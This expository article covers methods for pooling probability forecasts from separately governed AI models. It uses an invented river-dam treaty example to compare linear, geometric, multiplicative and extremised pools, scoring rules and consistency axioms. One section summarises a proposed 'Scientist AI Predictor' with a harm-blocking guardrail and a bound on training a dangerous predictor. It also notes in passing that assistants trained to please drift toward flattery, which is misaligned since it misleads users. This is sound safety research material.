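# Combining Forecasts of Consequences from Separately Governed AI Models

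## The setting: several AI models, several owners, one decision

Opinion pooling means combining several sources' probabilities for the same event into one. Statisticians and philosophers have worked on it since at least the 1960s, mostly with human experts in mind, such as a climate panel that must give a government a single figure or a jury that must settle the facts of a case. AI models now produce probability forecasts too, and different companies and states own them. When several owners must make one decision together, and each brings forecasts from its own model, they face the same pooling problem with the added difficulty that none of them can inspect the others' models.

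In an invented example, three countries share a river, and a treaty requires them to agree before anyone changes how the dam near its source releases water. Engineers have proposed a new schedule that holds back more of the spring melt for summer electricity and irrigation. This should make spring floods rarer, but it also leaves the reservoir fuller in summer, with less room to absorb a sudden storm, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. Each government has its own AI model, which gives the probability of a serious flood under each schedule. "Serious flood" means that the river rises past an agreed mark on the gauge at the downstream capital within five years.

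| Model | Flood if "adopt" | Flood if "keep" |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream country | 5% | 10% |
| Midstream country | 10% | 12% |
| Downstream country | 30% | 15% |

A *consequence forecast* is the probability of an outcome if someone takes a given action, and each model supplies two. The models disagree about whether the new schedule raises or lowers the risk. The schedule halves the risk according to the upstream figures and doubles it according to the downstream figures.

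Getting from this table to a decision takes three steps. Each model reports its probabilities. A *pooling rule*, a function that turns several probability forecasts into one, combines the reports. Then a decision rule acts on the pooled forecast, for instance "adopt unless the pooled flood risk rises by more than two percentage points". Each step can go wrong. A ministry passes each model's report to the negotiators, so the reported number may differ from the number the model computed. The pooling rule may throw away information. And the decision rule has to weigh flooded streets against summer electricity, a trade-off that probabilities alone can't settle.

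Even the reporting step needs some care, since the models have to answer the same question. *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives an example that carries over to the river. One model gives 10% for a severe flood, 40% for a minor one and 50% for none. Another gives 20% and 60% for the first two and leaves the third blank. Averaging the available numbers yields 15%, 50% and 50%, which add up to 115%. Pettigrew would fill the blank with the 20% implied by the second model's other two numbers before averaging. This works because the missing number follows from the others. If one government asks its model about floods above six metres and another asks about floods above eight, the reported probabilities don't determine the missing ones, so the governments would do well to write down the event, the gauge and the deadline before any model runs.

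### What separate governance changes

A laboratory can combine forecasts from its own models much more easily. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), for example, pooled language models' probabilities on the same subquestions and based each model's weight on the models' past forecasts. One team chose the pool, held all the data and set the weights.

*Separately governed models* are AI models trained and controlled by different organisations or states, none of which can inspect or retrain the others' models. The evidence behind each forecast stays private, as do the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). The upstream country may run its model on snowpack readings that it treats as a state secret. If it shares only a forecast of 5%, its neighbours cannot tell whether the number rests on those readings or on the same public satellite images that their own models used.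 The difference matters because combining two forecasts based on the same images comes close to counting one forecast twice.

Owners also cannot repair each other's models. If the midstream model has understated floods for ten years, the neighbouring owners can only give its forecasts less weight. To decide how much less, they need a record of its past forecasts, which its owner holds.

Owners also have a stake in the result. In the table, the upstream country, which sells the electricity, has the figures most favourable to the new schedule, and the downstream country, whose capital is on the floodplain, has the least favourable. The same table could result from honest differences in data or from each ministry slightly altering a number in its own favour before handing it over.

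Finally, the governments need to agree on a pooling rule, and the timing matters. A plain average of the three reports puts the flood risk at 15% under "adopt" and 12.3% under "keep", so keeping the old schedule looks safer. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another standard rule, gives 12.0% and 12.2%, so adopting looks slightly safer. Governments that choose the rule after seeing the reports are in effect choosing the answer. They are more likely to agree beforehand, when nobody knows whom the rule will favour.

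### Odds, calibration and the Brier score

A forecast is only worth pooling if someone can eventually check it. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats an event forecast as the probability that a question resolves "yes", given only the information available before the forecast date. The question must come with a criterion and a date for resolving it.

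Probabilities are often easier to handle as *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, because evidence multiplies the odds. A 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or one to four. Suppose the upstream model starts at 5%, or odds of one to 19, and then receives a soil reading that is three times as common before floods as otherwise. The odds become three to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 13.6%. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives the *log-odds* and turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds are 0 for a probability of 50%, about −1.39 for 20%, and about +1.39 for 80%. Log-odds also stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, which is useful here because the events that matter most are rare. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

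*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gave a 20% chance of flooding on fifty occasions and floods followed on ten of them, it is calibrated at that value. If floods followed on twenty-five, it badly understates the risk. A calibrated model can still be unhelpful. On a river that floods one year in ten, a model that outputs 10% every year is calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which years are riskier.

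The *Brier score* is stricter. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the flood comes and 0.09 if it doesn't. Over a decade with one flood, a model that always outputs 10% averages 0.09. A model that gives 50% in two of the years, one of them the flood year, and 0% in the other eight is also calibrated, but it averages 0.05. Forecasters call the second model sharper, and Xu and colleagues describe the aim of forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration.

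They also report that language-model forecasters often have trouble with calibration, and they warn that a good score can mislead if the model's training data already contained the outcomes of the test questions, because the score then measures memory rather than foresight. A laboratory can search its own training data for those outcomes. The three governments cannot search each other's, so they have reason to trust only the forecasts that each model submitted before the event.

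*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that several calibrated forecasts taken together may hold information that is absent from each one. Suppose that the river has three equally common types of year, and that it always floods in the first and third types and never in the second. One model can recognise only the first type, so it gives 100% in those years and 50% in all the others. A second model can recognise only the third type, and gives 100% in those years and 50% in all the others. Both are calibrated. When both give 50%, the year is of the second type and there is no flood, but any averaging formula still returns 50%. In this simple case, anyone who knows that both models are calibrated can deduce the pattern. In general, according to the same paper, one set of calibrated reports can fit many different underlying probabilities, and the parties would presumably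 need a long shared record to tell them apart.

### Three purposes of pooling

The philosophers Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single pooling strategy works for every occasion, partly because people pool opinions for different reasons. Three reasons matter in the river case.

The governments may want only the best estimate of the flood risk. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) calls this pooling on epistemic grounds, which means that the pooled number should track the truth and more competent sources should get more weight. Suppose the upstream model has by far the best record, and the governments average the reports with a weight of 0.6 on that model and 0.2 on each of the others. The pooled flood risk is then 11.0% under "adopt" and 11.4% under "keep".

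Or they may want a number that fairly represents what the members think. Dietrich and List call this a procedural reason, and it might require equal weights whatever the records look like. Equal weights give 15% and 12.3%, which reverses the ranking. Pettigrew, borrowing a distinction from Christian List, adds that a "group opinion" can be either a summary of the members' views or the opinion of the group as an agent in its own right. A river commission might print the first kind in its annual report. The second kind becomes important if the dam fails and a court asks what the commission believed.

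The third purpose is compromise. Dietrich and List describe a compromise as a case where each party may keep its own opinion and adopts the collective one only when acting for the group. In a consensus, by contrast, every party takes on the pooled opinion as its own. Under a compromise, the downstream government can sign a decision based on a pooled 15%, continue to believe 30%, and raise its levees accordingly. The pooled number doesn't have to be anyone's best estimate, as long as every party accepts it for the joint decision.

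Much of the evidence on pooling AI forecasts applies only to the first purpose. *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis* (French, 2012) separates the expert problem, in which one decision-maker consults several experts, from the group decision problem, in which the people with the opinions must also decide together. A further case, the textbook problem, arises when someone gathers judgments that experts made for other purposes. A researcher who queries ten language models and combines the answers is working on the expert problem, and can choose any weights that improve the score. The river governments have the group decision problem, and one of them may refuse to sign an agreement that uses the best-scoring weights.

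### The Scientist AI Predictor

A forecaster with no interest in the outcome would remove some of these difficulties. LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that ordinary AI assistants can be disinterested. Its *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that developers train assistants to please, which amounts to training them to care about the consequences of their outputs and leads to flattery and unintended goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative, the Scientist AI Predictor, which takes a question in ordinary language and returns a probability. One of its main purposes is to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause a specified harm.

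The Predictor's training data separate facts from claims. Measurements and proven theorems go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that somebody made a statement, with the source and date. If the dam authority has written that the spillway is sound, the data contain the fact that the authority wrote this, and the Predictor assigns a probability to the spillway being sound. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a starting distribution (the prior) on a fixed body of data.

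The other requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, is that training must not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor can still forecast those effects, including the effects of publishing its own forecast, but they are never used as a training signal in the same run. This would remove the model's own motive for misreporting but would not change the owner's motives.

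A separate layer of code, the guardrail, uses the Predictor's estimates to decide whether to block an output. It withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm by at least a set threshold, compared with withholding it. The same rule can be applied to the dam. On the downstream model's figures, the new schedule raises the flood risk from 15% to 30%, an increase of 0.89 in log-odds, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. On the upstream figures, the log-odds fall, so the guardrail would allow it. The comparison needs a safe default, and Bengio and colleagues note that cases where abstaining is itself risky call for separate analysis. This applies to the river, because the old schedule carries a flood risk of at least 10% on every model's figures.

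Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" means that using the Predictor behind the guardrail, over the whole course of its deployment, raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit the designers have set, compared with never answering at all. The bound is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

All possible Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by how far they fall short of the training target. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

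The proof is a few lines of algebra, and its force depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but do not prove it. For R, they reason that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their illustration, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and causing mass harm would require a wrong safety judgment on 100 turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. For C, they reason that training which ignores consequences contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors. They concede that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments alone could refute the claim that R is small but could not certify it. Their case for the Predictor's accuracy also assumes that, with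 enough computation, it converges on the posterior for the questions people will actually ask.

This argument covers disasters that need thousands of matching errors, but a single flood forecast that is twenty points too low could by itself change the result of the river vote. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from thin data or too little computation, deliberate misuse by people, and attempts to engineer the prior or the data to push the results in a harmful direction. Such attempts are a concern among separately governed models, because each government assembles its own training data and could give its Predictor a selective history of floods. The guarantee also covers only one Predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave to future work whether it still holds when several interact.

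Even if all three governments trained such Predictors on untampered data, the Predictors would still give different probabilities, because honesty in this design means being faithful to a prior and a dataset, and the datasets differ. Someone would have to combine the probabilities, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) argues that the right formula depends on where they come from: a weighted average if one of two rival interpretations is correct, or multiplied odds if the reports start from the same prior and draw on independent evidence.

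## Formulas for combining probabilities

If the three governments could put all their snowpack readings and gauge records into one file, they could compute a single probability from all the data and would not need a pooling rule. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan call this the optimal strategy in theory, and they quote the statisticians Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, who had earlier listed "company confidentiality" among the reasons it almost never happens. When the governments share only their probabilities, the most anyone can do is calculate how likely the event is given those probabilities, which usually contain much less information than the evidence did. A pooling formula is a shortcut to that answer, and each formula is right for only some kinds of sources.

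### Five pooling rules

Suppose that n sources report probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for the same yes/no event. Some rules also need weights w₁, …, wₙ, which add up to 1 and set how much each source counts.

The *linear pool* is the weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, reports of 0.3 and 0.8 give 0.55.

The *geometric pool* averages the log-odds instead:

log-odds of p = w₁ × (log-odds of p₁) + … + wₙ × (log-odds of pₙ)

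The log-odds of 0.3 and 0.8 are −0.85 and +1.39. Their average is 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57. If a question has more than two possible outcomes, the pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes/no event, this gives the same number as averaging the log-odds.

The *multiplicative pool* multiplies the odds:

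odds of p = (odds of p₁) × … × (odds of pₙ)

Here the odds are 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, a probability of 0.63. The rule has no weights, so every report counts in full.

The *median* is the middle report when the reports are sorted by value, or the average of the two middle reports if there is an even number of them. With two reports, it equals their average, which is 0.55 in this example.

*Extremising* moves a pooled probability away from one half by multiplying its log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1:

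log-odds of p = γ × (pooled log-odds)

Extremising with γ = 1.5 raises the geometric pool's 0.57 to 0.60. With n equally weighted sources, γ = n gives exactly the multiplicative pool, so the geometric, extremised and multiplicative pools differ only in the value of γ.

Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss pools that return a range instead of a single number, so that opinions of 20% and 40% become "between 20% and 40%".

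The table applies the five rules, with equal weights, to the pair 0.3 and 0.8 and to the river forecasts (5%, 10% and 30% under "adopt", and 10%, 12% and 15% under "keep").

| Rule | 0.3 and 0.8 | Flood if "adopt" | Flood if "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.55 | 15.0% | 12.3% |
| Median | 0.55 | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Geometric | 0.57 | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| Geometric, extremised by 1.5 | 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
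| Multiplicative | 0.63 | 0.25% | 0.27% |

The rules seem interchangeable on the first pair. For the river, their combined estimates of the flood risk under "adopt" range from 0.25% to 15%, although no model's estimate was below 5%.

### When each rule is right

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim compared the formulas in simulated settings where they could derive the true probability. They ran each setting for at least 100,000 rounds and checked which formula matched the observed frequency.

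Averaging is right when each report answers a different reading of the question and exactly one reading applies. In their example, someone asks about "Cambridge" without saying whether they mean the English or the American city. The claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. The river treaty could be ambiguous in the same way if it referred to "the gauge at the capital" when the capital has two gauges. If the forecasts for the two gauges are 0.3 and 0.8, and there is a 70% chance that a court would choose the first, the weighted average is 0.45. The weights are the probabilities that each reading applies, not measures of the sources' skill.

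Multiplying the odds is right when the sources start from the same prior of one half and their evidence is conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the event happens, one source's evidence doesn't help predict the other's. In the simulation, one model receives an image and the other receives the accompanying text. If both report 80%, their odds are four to one each, and multiplying them gives 16 to one, or about 94%, whereas averaging would give 80%.

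Independence is a strong condition. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a medical example with five tests for one disease. If one test tends to give a false positive whenever another does, a patient who treats the two as independent will become too sure of the diagnosis.

When both sources repeat the same evidence, the geometric pool is right, but so are the average and the median of the probabilities, because two calibrated sources with the same prior and the same evidence will give the same number. Multiplying would be wrong in this case.

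Two other cases from the same simulations distinguish the geometric pool from the linear one. In the first, the sources hold independent evidence but both report log-odds twice as large as they should. A report of 0.8 has odds of four to one, when the evidence justified only two to one, and a report of 0.3 should have been about 0.40. Multiplying the corrected odds gives a probability of 0.57, the same as the geometric pool of the original reports. In the second case, one source doubles its log-odds and the other halves them, so the right weights on the log-odds are one half and two instead of equal weights.

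In the second case, each source reports a whole distribution instead of one probability. Suppose an AI model fails 12 of 20 tasks in one test run and 18 of 20 in another, and each run yields a distribution for the model's underlying failure rate. The geometric pool of the two distributions is the distribution that 15 failures in 20 tasks would have produced. Multiplying them gives the distribution for 30 failures in 40 tasks, which is correct only if the two runs used different tasks.

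Tammet and colleagues do not cover the median. Its main advantage is that one bad report can't move it far. If the downstream government raised its "adopt" figure from 30% to 90%, the median would stay at 10%, while the linear pool would rise from 15% to 35%. The disadvantage is that the median would stay at 10% even if the government had good grounds for the 90%.

### Dividing out a shared prior

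The multiplicative pool gives a flood risk of 0.25% because it assumes a prior of one half, so it counts each forecast below 50% as new evidence against a flood. That prior is too high for a river with a serious flood risk of around 10%.

The algebra is short. Let o be the prior odds, which all the sources share, and let L₁ and L₂ be the factors by which the two sources' evidence multiplies those odds. The reports then have odds of o × L₁ and o × L₂. The right answer is o × L₁ × L₂. Multiplying the reports gives o × o × L₁ × L₂, which counts the prior twice. If the prior is one half, o is 1 and the extra factor does no harm. For any other prior it has to come out again:

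correct odds = (odds of p₁) × (odds of p₂) ÷ (prior odds)

If the prior is 0.3 and two sources report 0.3 and 0.8, the first report adds no evidence beyond the prior, so the combined probability should be 0.8. Multiplying the sources' odds of 3/7 and 4 gives 12/7, which is a probability of 0.63. Dividing 12/7 by the prior odds of 3/7 corrects the error, giving odds of 4, or a probability of 0.8.

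A correct pooled forecast can therefore be higher or lower than the individual reports, and the reports alone are not enough to determine which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of two experts who both report 25% based on independent evidence. If they both started at 50%, each found evidence against the claim and the combined probability is 10%. If they both started at 10%, each found evidence for it and the combined probability is 50%.

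Combining n sources requires removing the prior n − 1 times. If the three river models share a prior of 10%, the corrected pool gives 16.9% under "adopt" and 17.8% under "keep". The "keep" figure is higher than any of the three reports because the midstream and downstream reports are both above the prior and the upstream report equals it.

This correction needs a shared prior, which separately governed models may not have. The models are trained on different data, and a language model has no stated prior for floods on a particular river. The governments could agree on a base rate from the historical record and have each owner report how far its model moves the odds from that rate. This would still depend on every model using the agreed rate as its starting point.

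### Why averaging makes calibrated forecasts underconfident

In the simulation with the image and the text, suppose that each model's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, so each calibrated model reports either 80% or 20%. Both report 80% in about a third of the rounds, and the event happens in 94% of those rounds. When both report 20%, it happens in 6%. The average of the two reports is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second, which is too close to 50% both times.

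Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts for yes/no events is not itself calibrated unless the forecasts always agree. Suppose two calibrated sources report p₁ and p₂, with average m, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Because p₁ is calibrated, the mean of Y × p₁ over many questions equals the mean of p₁², and the same holds for p₂. The mean of Y × m is therefore the mean of (p₁² + p₂²)/2. If m were also calibrated, this would equal the mean of m². But (p₁² + p₂²)/2 exceeds m² by (p₁ − p₂)²/4, so the two means can match only if the sources never disagree. When they do disagree, the outcome varies with m more than it would if m were calibrated, which means that high values of m are too low and low values are too high.

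Gneiting and Ranjan extend the result to forecasts of quantities, such as the height of the river in metres. Averaging several bell curves tends to give a wider curve than the individual ones. The extra width is a defect if the sources were calibrated, but it helps if each curve was too narrow, and they suggest that this partly explains why averaging has done so well in practice. Similarly, if language models from several owners are all overconfident, averaging their forecasts would offset some of the overconfidence without anyone having to measure it.

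The theorem is consistent with the Cambridge example, where averaging was exactly right, because the sources there are not calibrated on the question as asked. Among all the rounds in which the first source reports 30%, the second reading applies half of the time, so the share in which the claim is true is not 30%. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that if sources are calibrated on their own evidence and sometimes disagree, a weighted average of their forecasts cannot be the correct combination. Governments that average their models' forecasts are therefore assuming that at least one of the models is miscalibrated, or accepting an underconfident answer.

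### Extremising

Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons in 2014 for moving an averaged forecast closer to 0% or 100%. First, probabilities are bounded. If the right forecast is 98%, a noisy forecaster can overshoot by at most two points but can undershoot by much more, so the average of many noisy forecasts falls short of 98%. Second, forecasters hold different information. Each one knows they have only some of it, so they stay fairly close to 50%. The group has more information than any member, so its forecast should be more extreme than the members' average.

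These reasons do not apply equally well to AI models. The argument about the ends of the scale depends on random error in each report, which an owner can reduce by running its model many times and averaging the results. The argument from different information still applies, because rerunning one model cannot supply the other governments' data.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, extremise with a formula that has one adjustable parameter, a factor γ that multiplies the average log-odds. They tested it on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used ways of combining them. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that someone who already has the outcomes can nearly always find a factor that would have improved the score. The fair test is to choose γ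 using one set of questions and apply it to later ones.

The right size of γ depends on how much the sources' evidence overlaps. A team whose members work closely together needs little extremising, according to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), and forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. The simulations by Tammet and colleagues give exact values for two sources:

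| Evidence behind the two reports | Best γ |
|---|---|
| Independent, both calibrated | 2 |
| The same observation | 1 (no extremising) |
| Independent, both reporting half the log-odds they should | 4 |
| One shared observation and one private observation each | 1.2 |

In the last case, 1.2 is only the best compromise, because the correct adjustment changes from round to round depending on whether the shared observation agrees with the private ones. This case is probably the closest to the river example, which mixes public images and secret readings. The governments cannot see the mix, so they cannot derive γ and would have to estimate it from a shared record of past forecasts.

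For rare events, the standard formula can shift the pooled probability in the wrong direction. It moves probabilities away from 50%, so it lowered the pooled flood risk under "adopt" from 12.0% to 4.8%. But if the models share a prior of 10%, a pooled 12.0% means that they have, on balance, found evidence for a flood, so extremising should raise the figure. The correction is to multiply the distance from the prior's log-odds by γ, instead of the distance from zero. With γ at 1.5 and a prior of 10%, the result is 13.1% under "adopt" and 13.4% under "keep".

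### Scoring rules and the pools that match them

The justifications given so far for each formula depend on what the sources know and how their evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden found one that needs no assumption about either. It starts from *proper scoring rules*, which reward forecasts in such a way that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its true belief. The two best known are the quadratic score, which is the Brier score turned into a reward, and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

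Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match each proper scoring rule to one pool. The quadratic score goes with the linear pool and the logarithmic score with the geometric pool. Their main theorem compares the matching pool with copying one source picked at random, with chances equal to the weights. Whichever outcome occurs, the pool scores better than this on average, provided that the sources don't all agree. Of all possible forecasts, it also guarantees the largest improvement.

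When two sources forecast 0.3 and 0.8, copying one at random gives an average Brier score of 0.265 if the event happens and 0.365 if it doesn't. Forecasting their average, 0.55, scores 0.2025 and 0.3025, an improvement of 0.0625 either way. The table gives the improvement for three pools under both scores. A negative entry means that copying a random source would have been better.

| Forecast | Quadratic, event happens | Quadratic, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
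|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (linear) | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.116 | 0.185 |
| 0.57 (geometric) | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 0.63 (multiplicative) | 0.129 | −0.034 | 0.254 | −0.015 |

The proof uses a forecaster's stake in the outcome, defined as its score if the event happens minus its score if it doesn't. Under the quadratic score, the stake increases linearly with the reported probability. Under the logarithmic score, it equals the log-odds. The pool that matches each score is the forecast whose stake is the weighted average of the sources' stakes, so its expected advantage over a source drawn at random according to the weights is the same for both outcomes. A rival forecast with a better guarantee would therefore have to score higher than the pool whether or not the event happens. Someone who believed the pool's probability would then expect a higher score from reporting the rival's,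 which a proper score rules out.

Neyman and Roughgarden describe a commercial version. A forecaster who is paid by a proper score hires several experts, promises each a weighted share of that score, and submits the pool of their forecasts that matches the score. The forecaster then earns the same profit whatever happens.

Beating a randomly chosen source is a modest benchmark, because a forecast can do so and still be inaccurate. If the evidence behind 0.3 and 0.8 is independent and the prior is one half, the correct probability is 0.63, and both matching pools give answers too close to one half. The theorem is a safeguard for people who don't know how their sources are related, such as the river governments. They would still have to choose a score, and the choice depends on how much precision about rare disasters matters to them. The logarithmic score treats a flood risk of 1% as very different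 from 0.1%, while the quadratic score treats them as nearly the same.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

Most practical disagreement is about whether to average probabilities or log odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities (the linear pool), and the comments under it include many of the arguments against.

The essay's first argument is that averaging log-odds separately for each outcome can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes, A, B and C, must occur. The first expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. The second expert puts the 50% on B and the third puts it on C, with 25% on each of the others. By symmetry each outcome should get a third. Averaging the log-odds for A alone gives 32.5%, and the same for B and C, so the total is 97.5%. One commenter proposed rescaling the three numbers, and the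 geometric pool does give a third each when applied to all three outcomes at once. The author replied that the probability of A would then depend on whether anybody had also asked about B and C. For the river, the pooled risk of a serious flood could change when someone added a separate question about minor floods.

A second argument for the linear pool is that it limits the effect of an unreliable source. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one source among ten can move their average by at most a tenth, whereas log-odds are unbounded and one source can move their average by any amount. If nine models give 10% and a faulty one gives one in a trillion, the linear pool falls to 9% and the geometric pool to under 1%. The essay also points out that decisions depend on probabilities. The expected cost of a flood is proportional to its probability, and if one of two sources puts a serious event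 at 1% or 3%, a tiny number from the other shouldn't make that difference negligible.

Defenders of averaging log-odds reply that the linear pool throws away well-founded confidence. The average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and so is the average of 10% and one in a trillion. A commenter gave the example of a lottery where nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth person puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Averaging log-odds also gives the same result whether the update on shared evidence happens before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity.

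Some evidence also supports averaging log-odds. Commenters reported that on single yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, averaged log-odds and medians consistently beat averaged probabilities. One of them also simulated experts who watch the same random process but stop at different, unknown times. Averaging log-odds did better across a wide range of settings because it gives more weight to extreme forecasts, which tend to come from the experts who watched longest and deserve more weight. For example, suppose two models are calibrated, but one always gives 50% because it has no evidence, while the other gives either 90% or 10%. Someone who receives 50% and 90% should answer 90%, even without knowing which model gave which forecast. The linear pool gives 70% and the geometric pool 75%.

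The Metaculus results may overstate the benefit of averaging log-odds. When all the reports are on the same side of 50%, the geometric pool is always at least as far from 50% as the linear pool. Some of its advantage may therefore come from this mild, incidental extremising, and an extremised linear pool might do as well. The results also come from large crowds of people, and with three AI models, one bad report has far more influence than it would in a crowd of a hundred, which favours the linear pool or the median.

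Another commenter reversed the lottery example. Ten people estimate the chance that a person will be infected within a year by a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and put the chance at about one in 100 million. The tenth checks a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and estimates one in ten. The ten numbers are the same as in the lottery, but now the tenth person is right and the linear pool is much closer to the truth than the geometric one. The downstream government's 30% could likewise be a mistake or the only forecast based on the relevant data, and the governments would need to find out which before choosing between 15% and 12%.

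## Which consistency properties a pooled forecast can have

The three governments can't tell from the reports alone whether the downstream government's 30% is a mistake, but they can agree in advance on how a pooling rule should behave, whatever the reports turn out to be. Statisticians and philosophers have stated such requirements as axioms and worked out which formulas satisfy them. Some attractive combinations of axioms can't be satisfied by any formula. *Every pooling rule has its world* points out that the axioms don't determine which formula is right for a given set of sources. The axioms do show which arguments about procedure each formula leaves open.

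### Four properties

*Unanimity* means that if every model reports the same probability for an event, the pooled forecast is that probability. A weaker version applies only when the models agree on every event on the list. A minister would struggle to explain why the river commission used 17% when all three models gave 12%. But 17% would be correct if the models shared a prior of 10% and each had moved to 12% on independent private evidence.

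*Event-by-event pooling* means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities reported for that event. This stops anyone from changing the pooled flood risk by asking extra questions. The geometric pool lacks the property. It put the flood risk at 12.0% under "adopt" and 12.2% under "keep". Suppose someone now asks about spring and summer floods separately, and the models disagree about the mix under "keep":

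| Model | Spring flood | Summer flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Midstream | 6% | 6% | 88% |
| Downstream | 3% | 12% | 85% |

Each model's total is unchanged, but the geometric pool over the three outcomes gives a total flood risk of 10.7%. If the models agree about the mix under "adopt", the pooled risk there stays at 12.0%, so the old schedule now looks safer. A party that wanted this result could have got it by proposing a more detailed questionnaire.

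*External Bayesianity* means that pooling forecasts and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. For example, when the river's daily public gauge readings arrive, each government could update its own model or the commission could update the pooled forecast, and the result should be the same. Elkin and Pettigrew give a legal reason to want this property. If a company is liable whenever its collective probability of causing an injury exceeded some threshold, a pooling rule without it could make the company liable under one order of calculation but not the other.

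*Preservation of independence* means that if every model treats two events as unrelated, the pooled forecast does too. If all three models treat a wet spring as irrelevant to whether a factory delivers new turbines late, but the pooled forecast links the two, the link looks like an error introduced by pooling.

Copying one fixed model every time satisfies all four requirements, so the theorems concern which other rules do. Elkin and Pettigrew call this copying rule a dictatorship and say it is sometimes sensible, such as when the head of an intelligence agency has seen every report the other officers have seen. That condition is hard to establish when models are governed separately, because no government can show its neighbours that its model has all the information theirs have.

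### Event-by-event pooling forces an average

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that with three or more possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that has both unanimity and event-by-event pooling. The core of the argument is short. Take three outcomes: a severe flood, a minor flood and no flood. Let s be the list of probabilities that the models report for a severe flood, and m the list for a minor one. Event-by-event pooling means that some function F turns s into the pooled probability of a severe flood, some function G does the same for m, and some function H does it for "any flood", whose list is s + m. The pooled probabilities have to add up, so

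H(s + m) = F(s) + G(m).

If every model gives a minor flood zero probability, unanimity makes G(m) zero, so H(s) = F(s). Setting s to zero instead shows that H(m) = G(m). The three functions are therefore the same, and pooling the sum of two lists gives the sum of their pooled values. The only functions that do this and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, and unanimity makes the weights add up to 1.

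With two outcomes, the pooled probabilities of "flood" and "no flood" only have to sum to 1. Many pooling rules satisfy this condition, including the geometric pool.

The theorem rules out some arrangements the governments might want, such as using the upstream model's probability for severe floods and the midstream model's for minor ones. Suppose the upstream model gives 10% for severe, 40% for minor and 50% for none, and the midstream model gives 20%, 60% and 20%. Using this arrangement, with an equal average for no flood, gives 10%, 60% and 35%, or 105% in total. The theorem also rules out taking the median. If three models give 60/20/20, 20/60/20 and 20/20/60, the median is 20% for each outcome, so the total is 60%. Rescaling would bring the total to 100%, but then each pooled probability would depend on the reports for the other outcomes.

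### Averaging conflicts with shared evidence

Averaging forecasts before updating on new evidence can give a different result from averaging them afterward. For example, two models give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. New evidence then arrives that is four times as likely if the event occurs as if it does not, so it multiplies the odds by four. Averaging first gives 0.5, which the evidence raises to 0.80. Updating first raises the two forecasts to 0.5 and 0.94, which average 0.72.

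| Rule | Pool, then update | Both models update, then pool | Only the first model updates, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Geometric | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Multiplicative | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

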